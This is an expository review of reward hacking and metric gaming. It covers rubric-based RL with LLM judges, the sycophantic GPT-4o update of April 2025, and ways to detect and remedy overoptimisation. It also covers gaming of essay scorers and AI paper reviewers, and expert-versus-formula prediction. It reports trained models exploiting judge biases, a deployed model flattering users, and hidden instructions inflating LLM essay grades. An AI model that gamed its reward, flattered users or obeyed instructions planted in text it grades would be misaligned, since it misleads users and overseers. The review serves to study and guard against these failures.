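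Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated two ways such a reward can fail. The judge may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may leave something out. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers. At each stage, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had only just begun to credit and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. They call this the exploitation rate.

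| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| Score on HealthBench, a separate medical test | Peaked at 0.293, then lost a quarter of its gain | Still rising at the end, at 0.316 |

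Agreement was 83%, but training steered answers towards the other 17% of cases. The weak judge's mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. It marked a criterion with several parts as met when the answer satisfied only some of them, credited the answer with things it didn't contain, or accepted something that was merely on the same topic. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake about one-seventh as often.

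Using a stronger judge didn't fix the flaws in the rubrics. After training with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answer for 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answer for 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults, so the trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

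All the judges were models, and no doctor compared the two sets of answers, so the 78.4% may partly reflect the panel's bias against long answers. The drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether rubrics with more penalties would prevent it, and they trained each version only once.

Better rubrics can make training more effective. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers at Meta split vague criteria into narrower ones and removed those that were redundant or misleading. Training on these rubrics raised the reward by up to 160%, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier rubrics. A higher reward is weak evidence of improvement by itself, but the trained models also improved on two benchmarks not used in training.

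Experts' own work can help to correct a rubric before anyone trains on it. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a judge at first rated a model's writing above that of expert authors. An LLM then repeatedly revised the instructions for generating rubrics, using cases where the model's text had scored higher than the expert's. On papers not used for the revisions, the experts went from 4.2 points behind to 2.76 points ahead. The early rubrics had, for example, penalised experts for deliberate omissions. Preferring experts is a sensible minimum requirement for such a score, but a judge could also meet it by recognising signs of human authorship unrelated to quality. The researchers told the LLM revising the instructions to avoid such signs.

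### Translation systems tuned to learned metrics

Researchers have been training systems on metrics longest in machine translation. Early systems were trained on measures of word overlap such as BLEU, and according to Gehrmann, some learned to write clumsy text full of the right words. Metrics that compare meaning reduced the problem. They also led to a sensible routine of checking a metric before training on it. Researchers published one such metric, BLEURT, compared it with human ratings at WMT, the field's annual conference and competition, and only then tried it as a reward.

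Training against a learned score can help. A paper on Direct Quality Optimization in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* used a learned estimate of translation quality in place of human preferences. Both human evaluation and automatic metrics showed that the translations improved. Training on only some of the languages improved the others too, which suggests that the model learned more than tricks specific to the metric. Revision with APRES had a similar result, as readers preferred most of the rewritten papers.

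Human evaluation is still needed to find out how much of an increase in a learned score reflects better quality. Many translation systems produce several candidates and choose one with a learned metric, which is best-of-n selection. Others use minimum Bayes risk decoding, which chooses the candidate that a metric rates as most similar to the rest. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organisers of the WMT25 competition warned that their automatic ranking might favour these systems. They treated it as provisional and made the human ranking official. According to Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, the competition covered 60 systems and 30 language pairs, and professional annotators assessed translations for half of the pairs.

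A metric can also become less useful as the systems it scores improve. *North Small Translate* (2026), on a translation model from Cohere, reports that two of the best-known learned metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, no longer correlate well with human evaluation. Cohere's researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge instead. The older metrics may have declined partly because developers optimised heavily against them, but good translations are also harder to tell apart than bad ones.

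Newer judges need checking against people too. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an LLM judge that ranked the entries in the 2026 competition without seeing reference translations. Translations that people produced by correcting a machine's output had the best average rank, 1.3, while those that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected versions may have been more polished, or the judge may prefer translations that follow the structure of the source closely, as machine output tends to. The judge's developers say that only human judgements can settle which explanation is right. If the judge does have that preference, training on its scores would teach a system to translate more literally.

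### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In May it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which linked the behaviour to the rewards used in training.

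The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably added to the problem because they can favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment isolating the cause.

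OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new version looked good, and users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy, and it released the new version. It later said that the release had been the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it missed largely the same problems as the ratings. If people enjoy flattery, a more flattering model will please them in a short test as well as in training. New data help only if they measure something closer to the target than the ratings do.

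### Signs that training has gone too far

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum. An LLM judge's score $J$ for an answer consists of true quality $r_{\text{true}}$, the judge's bias $B$ in favour of things like length or flattery, and random noise $\epsilon$:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon.$$

Reward hacking means that the average of $B$ grows during training. The judge's score alone isn't enough to detect this, because a rise in $B$ increases the score just as a rise in quality would. Someone has to measure quality separately, at least on a sample.

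In a deliberately extreme case, Sahoo and Shenk (2026, *Better Call Reward*) trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and total words but ignored whether the answer was right. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2% while the reward rose steadily. The reward was a hand-written formula rather than a learned score, but it measured the kind of surface features that learned scores can pick up.

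They tracked two measures of divergence. One is the correlation between the training reward and the true reward over a moving window of recent answers, where the true reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The other, the regret gap, is the gain in the training reward beyond what the gain in true reward would justify:

$$\text{RG}_t = \big[\bar r_p(t) - \bar r_p(0)\big] - a\big[\bar r_t(t) - \bar r_t(0)\big].$$

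Here $\bar r_p$ and $\bar r_t$ are smoothed averages of the training and true rewards. The constant $a$ converts true reward into units of training reward and comes from the first tenth of training, when the two rewards supposedly still rise together. At the end of training, the correlation was −0.02 and the gap was 1.10.

Both measures have drawbacks. The correlation stayed around zero for most of the run, so it showed that the reward was uninformative but did not show when things got worse. The regret gap relies on the two rewards being related early in training. If they are not, $a$ is close to zero and the gap mostly repeats the rise in the training reward.

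Simpler statistics revealed more. Before training, the model gave an answer in the required form 90% of the time, and afterwards only 10.9%. Its average response grew from 136 tokens (words or parts of words) early in training to about 250, close to the limit of 256. The reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit, and the final line with the answer got cut off, which anyone reading a few dozen responses would have noticed. When the model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6%, though the later figure is based on only about 35 answers.

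When answers are either right or wrong, another useful measure is the false-pass rate, the share of failed attempts that the judge accepts. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses it to measure the gap between a rubric and the real outcome. If the rate rises during training, that is a clear warning that the gap is widening.

In *Autorubric* (2026), a model's average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the training data and then declined. The decline indicates a problem with the training other than overoptimisation, in which the score still looks fine.

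### Comparing the remedies

Limiting distance is the standard precaution, but the evidence for it is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty made training settle earlier but didn't improve quality at any given distance, so it worked much like stopping sooner. They caution that this may depend on their settings. Sahoo and Shenk's model collapsed despite a distance penalty with $\lambda = 0.02$. A limit helps only if it is tight enough, and finding out how tight it must be requires measuring quality.

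Ensembles combine the scores of several reward models, for example by taking the average or the lowest. An answer that exploits one model's mistake then gains less, provided the others don't make the same mistake. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which this reduced overoptimisation, including one whose title reports that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". The reward hacking that remains fits the evidence that different LLM judges share many of their errors. Spending the money on one better judge can also help. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the strong judge cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in the medical runs and from 1.65 to 0.31 in the science runs.

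Retraining the reward model deals with the cause more directly. Experts label answers from the partly trained model, so that the score learns about the kind of answer training now produces. Gao and colleagues calculated the possible benefit by dividing a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

Four rounds instead of one would therefore add $1.39\,\beta d$ to the gold score, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. The formula also implies that doubling the number of rounds doubles the highest achievable quality, which can't continue indefinitely. The researchers did not run the experiment, so the formula supports retraining in principle but gives no reliable estimate of the gain. Retraining also can't correct a fault in the labels, so more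 thumbs-up ratings would not have stopped GPT-4o from flattering users.

Using separate scores for training and evaluation takes little effort and often exposes a problem. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the weak judge's reward kept rising to the end, while the panel's had already levelled off. A separate score is less useful if it shares the training score's biases. The panel found the faults in the strong judge's rubrics only when it stopped using those rubrics itself. A separate score also loses its independence if developers keep choosing whichever version it rates highest, because it then becomes a target too.

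Early stopping on fresh expert labels is the best-justified method, because it measures the target directly and needs no assumption about how the score fails. The obvious objection is that expert labels are expensive. If experts compare answers from two stages of training on 200 prompts, the share of prompts on which they prefer the later answer has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. With 1,000 prompts, the margin is about three points. The method will therefore catch large declines but miss small ones.

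Mahmoud and colleagues tested a cheaper signal than expert scoring. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns to meet the rubric. Within individual runs, the difference between them had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores, and its best value came within 100 training steps of the panel's best score. The signal can't detect faults in the rubric itself, so it is better suited to deciding when to consult experts than to replacing them. Because of the optimiser's curse, developers also need new expert labels for the version they choose.

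## What happens when people are rewarded by the score

Developers can stop training a model when its answers get worse, but people keep responding to a score for as long as it affects their grades, pay or careers. Even if no one cheats, this does harm when the score covers only part of their work and their time is limited.

### Neglecting what the score leaves out

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1976 that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts whatever it was meant to monitor. This is now called Campbell's law. One of his examples was school tests. Under ordinary teaching, they can show fairly well what pupils have learned, but once high scores become the purpose of teaching, the scores become less informative and the teaching gets worse. Goodhart's law covers only the scores becoming less informative.

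Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) turned this kind of argument into an economic model. Its main example was a debate about paying American teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills on the test, and preferred a fixed salary. The model shows that the opponents could be right even if the test measured basic skills perfectly.

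Suppose an author divides her time between writing up a study clearly and checking its results, and that the score reflects only the writing. With nothing riding on the score, she would choose to spend 20 hours on each. A reward for the score leads her to spend 30 hours on writing, which leaves her with less time and energy, so she cuts the checking to 12 hours. If an hour of writing adds one point of quality and an hour of checking adds two, the results are:

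| | Hours writing | Hours checking | Score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Reward for the score | 30 | 12 | 30 | 54 |

The score has risen by half while quality has fallen by a tenth. For each extra hour of writing, the author does 0.8 hours less checking, so the reward can improve quality only if an hour of writing adds more to it than 0.8 hours of checking. If an hour of either added the same amount, quality would rise from 40 to 42, though the author would also work two hours longer.

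Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a general rule for how strong the reward should be. If a person earns $\alpha$ for each point of the score, the best value is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}.$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. The $C$ terms are second derivatives of the person's cost of effort. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the amount of unmeasured effort lost for each unit of measured effort gained, which is 0.8 in the example. The denominator makes the reward weaker if the score is noisy (a large $\sigma^2$) and the person dislikes risk (a large $r$). In the example the numerator is $1 - 2 \times 0.8 = -0.6$, so the formula would penalise high scores. Authors could easily avoid that penalty by writing badly, so the best choice is not to reward the score.

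Whether rewarding presentation harms research depends on how the two kinds of effort interact (the sign of $C_{12}$), which the model can't determine. If writing clearly helps authors notice their own mistakes, $C_{12}$ is negative, and rewarding the writing leads to more checking as well.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that fixed pay is best in the extreme case where the unmeasured task is essential and people can move effort freely between tasks. This holds even for people who don't mind risk. The proof assumes that people do some good work without a bonus, which is plausible for teachers and scientists. A conference with limited space can't do the equivalent and accept everyone, so it can only choose how much acceptance depends on the score. The model implies that the score should count for less when the work it doesn't measure is more valuable or easier to neglect.

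### Essays written to mislead a machine

Some of the oldest evidence on gaming a score comes from automated essay scoring. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, developed the program e-rater. It predicts human grades from features such as grammar, vocabulary and organisation. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited specialists in writing, linguistics, testing and software to write essays that e-rater would grade higher or lower than they deserved.

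*Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the National Council of Teachers of English opposing machine scoring, summarises the results. Human readers were within one point of each other 92% of the time, but e-rater was within one point of them only 65% of the time. It graded essays too high more often than too low. Some essays that received its top grade, 6, but very low grades from readers repeated whole paragraphs or agreed with the question instead of analysing it. It undervalued essays with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions.

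ETS then added filters that flag this kind of repetition and send the essay straight to human raters (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014, *Stumping e-rater*). By the time e-rater began scoring GRE essays in 2008, it agreed well with people on ordinary essays, meaning ones that nobody had written to exploit the program. For those that take a position on an issue, its grades correlated at about 0.8 with a human reader's, compared with 0.74 between two human readers, according to ETS.

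ETS used e-rater only as a check on human grades. If e-rater's grade was within half a point of the human grade, the human grade stood. Otherwise a second person read the essay, and the final grade was the average of the two human grades. ETS expected that 41% to 47% of essays would still need more than one human reader.

Essays from mainland China gave ETS a reason for this caution. In a sample from 2009 and 2010, e-rater gave issue essays by candidates there an average of 3.41, while human readers gave them 2.96, a gap of 0.68 standard deviations. Researchers at ETS suspected that candidates were using memorised passages, which were fluent but off topic. The gap was smaller for essays that had to analyse a particular argument, where memorised text is harder to fit in, which supported their suspicion. But experts who reread some of the essays where the scores differed most also concluded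 that e-rater gave too much credit for length and penalised language errors too little, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap.

A similar gap, of up to 0.60, existed in essays from 2006 and 2007, before e-rater had any role in GRE grades. If memorisation was the cause, the candidates must have been trying to impress human readers, and the memorised text raised the program's scores more than the readers' scores.

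Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* describes a program that produces incoherent essays containing the features that scoring systems reward. Several systems gave these essays high grades. Researchers at ETS later built a filter that recognises the program's essays, but Perelman objects that no student could have run the program during an exam. He built it to show that students could add the same features to any essay, and a filter that recognises one program's output won't necessarily catch students who do this.

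Many newer systems use large language models (LLMs). *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reviews evidence that stock phrases and off-topic text could have an outsized effect on the scores of earlier systems, and argues that the rise of LLMs makes testing for this important again. Unlike earlier systems, LLMs may also obey instructions inside the text they are grading. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4.1 graded 100 pupils' essays with and without an added instruction to the grader. Adding the instruction raised the grade by 6.43 points on average on a 27-point scale, and by at least 2 points for every essay. But this was a small test of one model from 2025, and newer models may resist such instructions better.

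### Rewriting papers for AI reviewers

Most conferences forbid authors to hide instructions in their papers, but authors may generally use an LLM to improve their prose. Baumann and colleagues tested how much such rewriting can raise the ratings that AI reviewers give. They chose 60 ICLR 2026 submissions at random, had an LLM rewrite each one in response to an AI review, and had AI reviewers rate the result. Nobody ran new experiments or supervised the rewriting. They tested 24 combinations of two rewriting models, four sets of instructions and three reviewing models.

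Ratings rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly every combination. Rewriting a paper cost about \$0.25. The gain is modest but could matter for a paper near the cutoff. An author could expect some gain without knowing which of the three models would review the paper. GPT reviewers tended to raise their ratings more than Claude did, possibly because both rewriting models were GPT models.

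The rewritten papers also became more alike. The average embedding similarity between two papers' abstracts and introductions rose by 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529, which is about one standard deviation of the similarities between pairs. Baumann and colleagues warn that scientific writing could converge on whatever style AI reviewers reward. However, two closely related models rewrote all the papers, so the increase may reflect those models' habits more than the reviewers' preferences.

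Hatzel and colleagues ran a larger test on 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review. One model, Qwen3.6-35B, both reviewed and edited each paper over ten rounds. In one version, it could make only superficial edits. In another, its instructions followed those of Baumann and colleagues but left out anything that might invite changes of substance. The third allowed any edit, including invented results. The researchers also had the model rate the unedited papers again to measure how much the scores varied by chance.

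| Treatment of the papers | Score rose | No change | Score fell | Average change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, rated again | 27% | 45% | 28% | −0.03 |
| Superficial edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% | 0.20 |
| Instructions adapted from Baumann and colleagues | 31% | 44% | 25% | 0.07 |
| Any edits, including invented results | 36% | 36% | 28% | 0.10 |

Scores rose for 36% of papers after superficial edits and for 27% when nothing had changed, so the edits added only about nine percentage points. The edits had more effect on rejected papers (0.32 standard deviations) than on accepted ones (0.13).

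Allowing the model to invent results did not make its editing more effective. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training kept it from fabricating much evidence, or that its changes to the methods made the papers inconsistent. An author willing to commit fraud might therefore do better than the model.

The adapted instructions had no significant effect by the study's strict standard. Hatzel and colleagues argue that the original instructions did not limit the rewriting to cosmetic changes and may have encouraged substantial ones, which could explain part of the 0.45-point gain. But their study also used a different rewriting model, reviewer and set of papers, any of which could explain the difference.

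### Was the higher score deserved?

A paper that explains the same study more clearly may deserve a somewhat higher rating. Baumann and colleagues think the gains in their experiment were mostly undeserved. The rewriting models added cautious words such as "may" and emphatic ones such as "robust", and the more substantive additions were mostly interpretations that the experiments did not support. Unsupported interpretations make a paper worse, but counts of words don't measure whether the papers became clearer overall. Hatzel and colleagues leave open whether the higher ratings in their own study were deserved, because the model often reorganised the text, which can help readers.

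Hatzel and colleagues say the best test is to have people review both versions of each paper, but neither study did this. Experts would rate the original and the rewrite without knowing which was which, and would judge soundness and clarity separately. If their overall ratings rose as much as the AI reviewer's, the gain would be deserved. If they saw an improvement only in clarity, a small rise in the overall rating could still be fair, but a rise in the AI's soundness rating would not be. A third version, edited for clarity by someone who hadn't seen any AI review, would also help. Comparing it with the rewrite would show how much of the gain came from writing for the AI reviewer.

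This test would need more than 60 papers. If different people rated the two versions and disagreed as much as the NeurIPS reviewers did in 2014, the average difference across 60 papers would have a margin of error of about ±0.44 points, almost as large as the gain itself. With 300 papers, the margin would be about ±0.20. Fewer papers would be enough if the same experts compared the two versions side by side, as the readers of APRES's revisions did. Those readers usually preferred the revision, but APRES had stricter limits on what it could change, so Baumann and colleagues' rewrites might not do as well.

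### Waiting for a score that resists gaming

Baumann and colleagues conclude that conferences should not let AI judgements affect acceptance until the systems meet two conditions. AI reviews must preserve the variety of opinion among human experts, and authors must not be able to easily raise their scores without improving the science. Organisers would test the second condition by trying to manipulate a system before using it. Meeting both conditions would not be enough to justify automation, since conferences would also have to settle questions such as who is accountable for mistakes.

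Hullman agrees that gaming is a serious concern but argues that no AI reviewer can be completely resistant to it. Citing Holmstrom and Milgrom, Hullman argues that scientific quality doesn't reduce to a small set of stable signals, so any signal that affects which papers get attention encourages authors to work on it at the expense of other things. Rewarding robustness checks, for example, could draw effort away from developing better theories, even if every check were honest. Hullman would instead have developers state each signal's weaknesses and trade-offs openly.

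The two positions are closer than they look. Hullman rejects the demand for a score that nobody can game, but Baumann and colleagues require only that gaming not be trivial. A conference can measure how hard its score is to game by finding out how much an undeserved point costs an author. If the gains in the rewriting experiment were mostly undeserved, a point costs well under a dollar, which is too little for a score that affects careers.

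Hullman is right that passing such a test offers no lasting guarantee, because authors will look for weaknesses that the organisers didn't think of. But describing a weakness doesn't remove it, and a public description may help authors exploit it. A sensible minimum is to test the system against known kinds of manipulation before it influences acceptance, and to state the trade-offs that remain.

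Waiting would not entirely remove authors' incentive to write for AI reviewers, because some reviewers already use LLMs, even where conferences forbid it. Detection software classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. At ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, organisers rejected 497 papers after finding that some reviewers had used LLMs despite agreeing not to.

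### Human reviewers can be swayed too

Presentation can also sway people, as the memorised passages in GRE essays suggest. E-rater's predictions of human grades hardly improved when ETS added measures of topic-specific vocabulary, and the researchers concluded that the human graders had given little weight to content. This is weak evidence, because vocabulary is a crude measure of content, but it suggests that human grades can depend heavily on form. Human review can also be corrupt, as when groups of researchers agree to favour each other's papers.

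Baumann and colleagues accept that human review is flawed but argue that different reviewers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, and that a trick that works on one person may fail on the next. By contrast, the same rewriting strategy raised ratings from all three AI reviewers. This is a good argument against giving every paper to the same few models, but it is weaker where human reviewers share a bias, such as a preference for confident prose.

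Authors can also have an AI reviewer rate draft after draft before the deadline and submit the version with the highest score. Few could persuade an expert to review ten drafts. A conference could make this harder by keeping its exact system private, but Baumann and colleagues want organisers to publish their prompts and model versions so that outsiders can audit them.

Nobody has shown whether human reviewers would resist the same rewrites better than AI reviewers do. The e-rater study comes closest, since the human readers agreed with each other far more often than with the program. But the writers in that study tried to mislead the program, not the readers. A fair comparison would have some authors write to impress an AI reviewer and others write to impress human reviewers, with the same time and money. Experts with enough time to check the work closely would then judge how much of each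 group's gain was deserved.

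## Whether experts improve on the score by overruling it

The tests described so far mostly treat expert judgement as the standard a score has to meet. But when the outcome later becomes known, such as whether a new employee stays in the job, researchers can check the experts as well. Experts have often predicted such outcomes less accurately than a simple formula, so an expert who overrules a score may not improve the decision.

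### Clinical and statistical prediction

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making a forecast from facts about a person, such as test results and life history. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts and makes a judgement, while in the statistical method a fixed rule combines them. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and the statistical method did at least as well in nearly all of them.

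*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covers 136 studies that compared experts with formulas on a wide range of outcomes. Grove and others published the full meta-analysis in 2000. The experts were more accurate in no more than 5% of the studies, according to Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The rest include ties, so this doesn't mean that experts were usually much worse. But a tie is still a reason to use the formula when experts' time is expensive.

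Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that even a very crude formula can predict better than experts. The psychology faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 graduate students some years after admitting them. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated only 0.19 with these later ones. A regression on test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college reached 0.38 on students not used to fit it. Putting the three numbers on a common scale and adding them with equal weights gave 0.48.

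The committee's figure is weak evidence by itself. It covers only 23 students, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.6. The committee had also chosen these students partly by its own ratings, and range restriction lowers such a correlation. The pattern across several studies is more convincing. This table gives the correlation of each kind of forecast with the outcome:

| Outcome | Average judge | Model of the judge | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
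|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis, 29 psychologists judging | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, 80 Illinois students judging | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, 41 Oregon students judging | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, admissions committee judging | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The "model of the judge" is a regression trained to predict a judge's forecasts and then used in the judge's place. It did better than the judge on average in every study, and for 26 of the 29 psychologists individually. The model applies the same weights every time, so it avoids the variation that mood and irrelevant details cause in a judge's forecasts. A quality score trained on experts' ratings could similarly predict an outcome better than the experts it learned from. That wouldn't necessarily mean it had captured anything subtle about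 their expertise, since Dawes found that models with random weights of the correct sign did about as well as the models of the judges.

Crude weights work because adding up several indicators cancels part of the error in each. If $M$ standardised indicators have an average correlation of $r$ with the outcome and $c$ with each other, their sum has a correlation with the outcome of

$$\frac{Mr}{\sqrt{M + M(M-1)c}}.$$

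Three indicators with $r = 0.3$ and $c = 0.2$ reach 0.44 together.

Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did. A journal could do the same by asking reviewers about specific qualities of a paper and using a formula to combine their answers.

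### The broken leg

Dawes could find no study in which experts beat a formula when both used the same recorded information. Outside such studies, experts often have information that the formula doesn't use. In Meehl's famous example, described in the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but a clinician who knows that the man has just broken his leg should overrule it.

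Bayes' rule shows how strong such a fact has to be. Suppose the formula gives the man a 90% chance of going, or odds of nine to one. A new fact makes staying home more likely than going only if it is more than nine times as common among people who stay home as among people who go. A broken leg easily meets that standard. If looking tired is only twice as common among those who stay home, it lowers the chance of going from 90% to 82%, and the formula's prediction should stand.

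Meehl thought mental health professionals rarely have facts as clear as a broken leg. Reviewers of scientific papers may have them more often, particularly when the score is based only on the title and abstract. A counterexample to the main theorem is a good reason to reject a paper with a high score, and a much stronger one than finding the paper unexciting.

To find out whether experts can tell the two situations apart, researchers have studied people who see an algorithm's recommendation and are free to ignore it.

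### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service work like that in call centres or data entry. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. The main outcome was how long new workers stayed, because the median job lasted only 99 days and the first weeks were paid training.

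The researchers estimate that workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. They could separate the test's effect from general trends because sites began using it at different times. They also examined 91,000 hires made by 445 managers after the test was introduced, counting an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired. Managers' exceptions averaged 22% of the most they could have made.

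Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, which suggests that they didn't make exceptions only when they knew something useful. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, their hires' stays were about 6% shorter, compared with those of other managers at the same site with similar applicants. The researchers also looked at better-rated applicants whom a manager had passed over and the firm hired in a later month. Applicants rated green stayed roughly 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and those rated yellow stayed 12% longer. Managers did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity, since the available figures on output per hour showed no benefit from exceptions.

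The study has an important gap because the firms recorded hires but not job offers. Some apparent exceptions may have happened because the green applicants turned the job down. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues kept only cases with at least as many green applicants as places, which makes this explanation less likely. They also warn against applying their findings to more complex work, citing research by Li and Agha in which reviewers of grant proposals added useful information about scientific quality beyond what CVs and other quantitative measures provided.

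### Judges who overruled a risk score

In American bail hearings, a judge decides whether a defendant goes free before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm predicted the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overruled it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

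A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people, so comparing raw misconduct rates would be unfair. For each judge $j$, the researchers calculated

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{\text{alg}}(R_j),$$

where $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the defendants the judge released, and $M_{\text{alg}}(R_j)$ is what it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share $R_j$, starting with those at lowest risk. A positive $\Delta_j$ means that the judge did worse than the algorithm.

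The second term is hard to measure because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows what they would have done. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could use differences between judges to estimate it. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if everyone below that score had been released.

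On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled recommendations at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as the other judges and for defendants who looked similar on the recorded data, so their advantage probably came from information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the less accurate judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

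This is good evidence that some experts have useful private information, but a court can't use it to decide which judges to trust. The accurate judges had similar experience and backgrounds to the rest, except that they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The estimates for individual judges were also too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably.

The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. A reviewer who spends a day with a paper has a better chance of finding something the score missed. The bail study therefore shows that quick overrides can do harm, but it is weaker evidence about careful ones.

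### Combining two judgements instead of choosing between them

In many organisations, an expert sees the algorithm's answer and then makes the decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. Across 370 comparisons, the combination did on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

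Beating the better of the two is demanding, because that may be the AI in one task and the person in another. A combination can improve on the person without beating the AI. The average also obscures that combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) cites the detection of fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73% of the time, as a case where giving people the final say made the results worse. A person who is less accurate than the AI may also be poor at recognising when it is wrong. Combinations did better on tasks that involved creating content than on those that involved making decisions.

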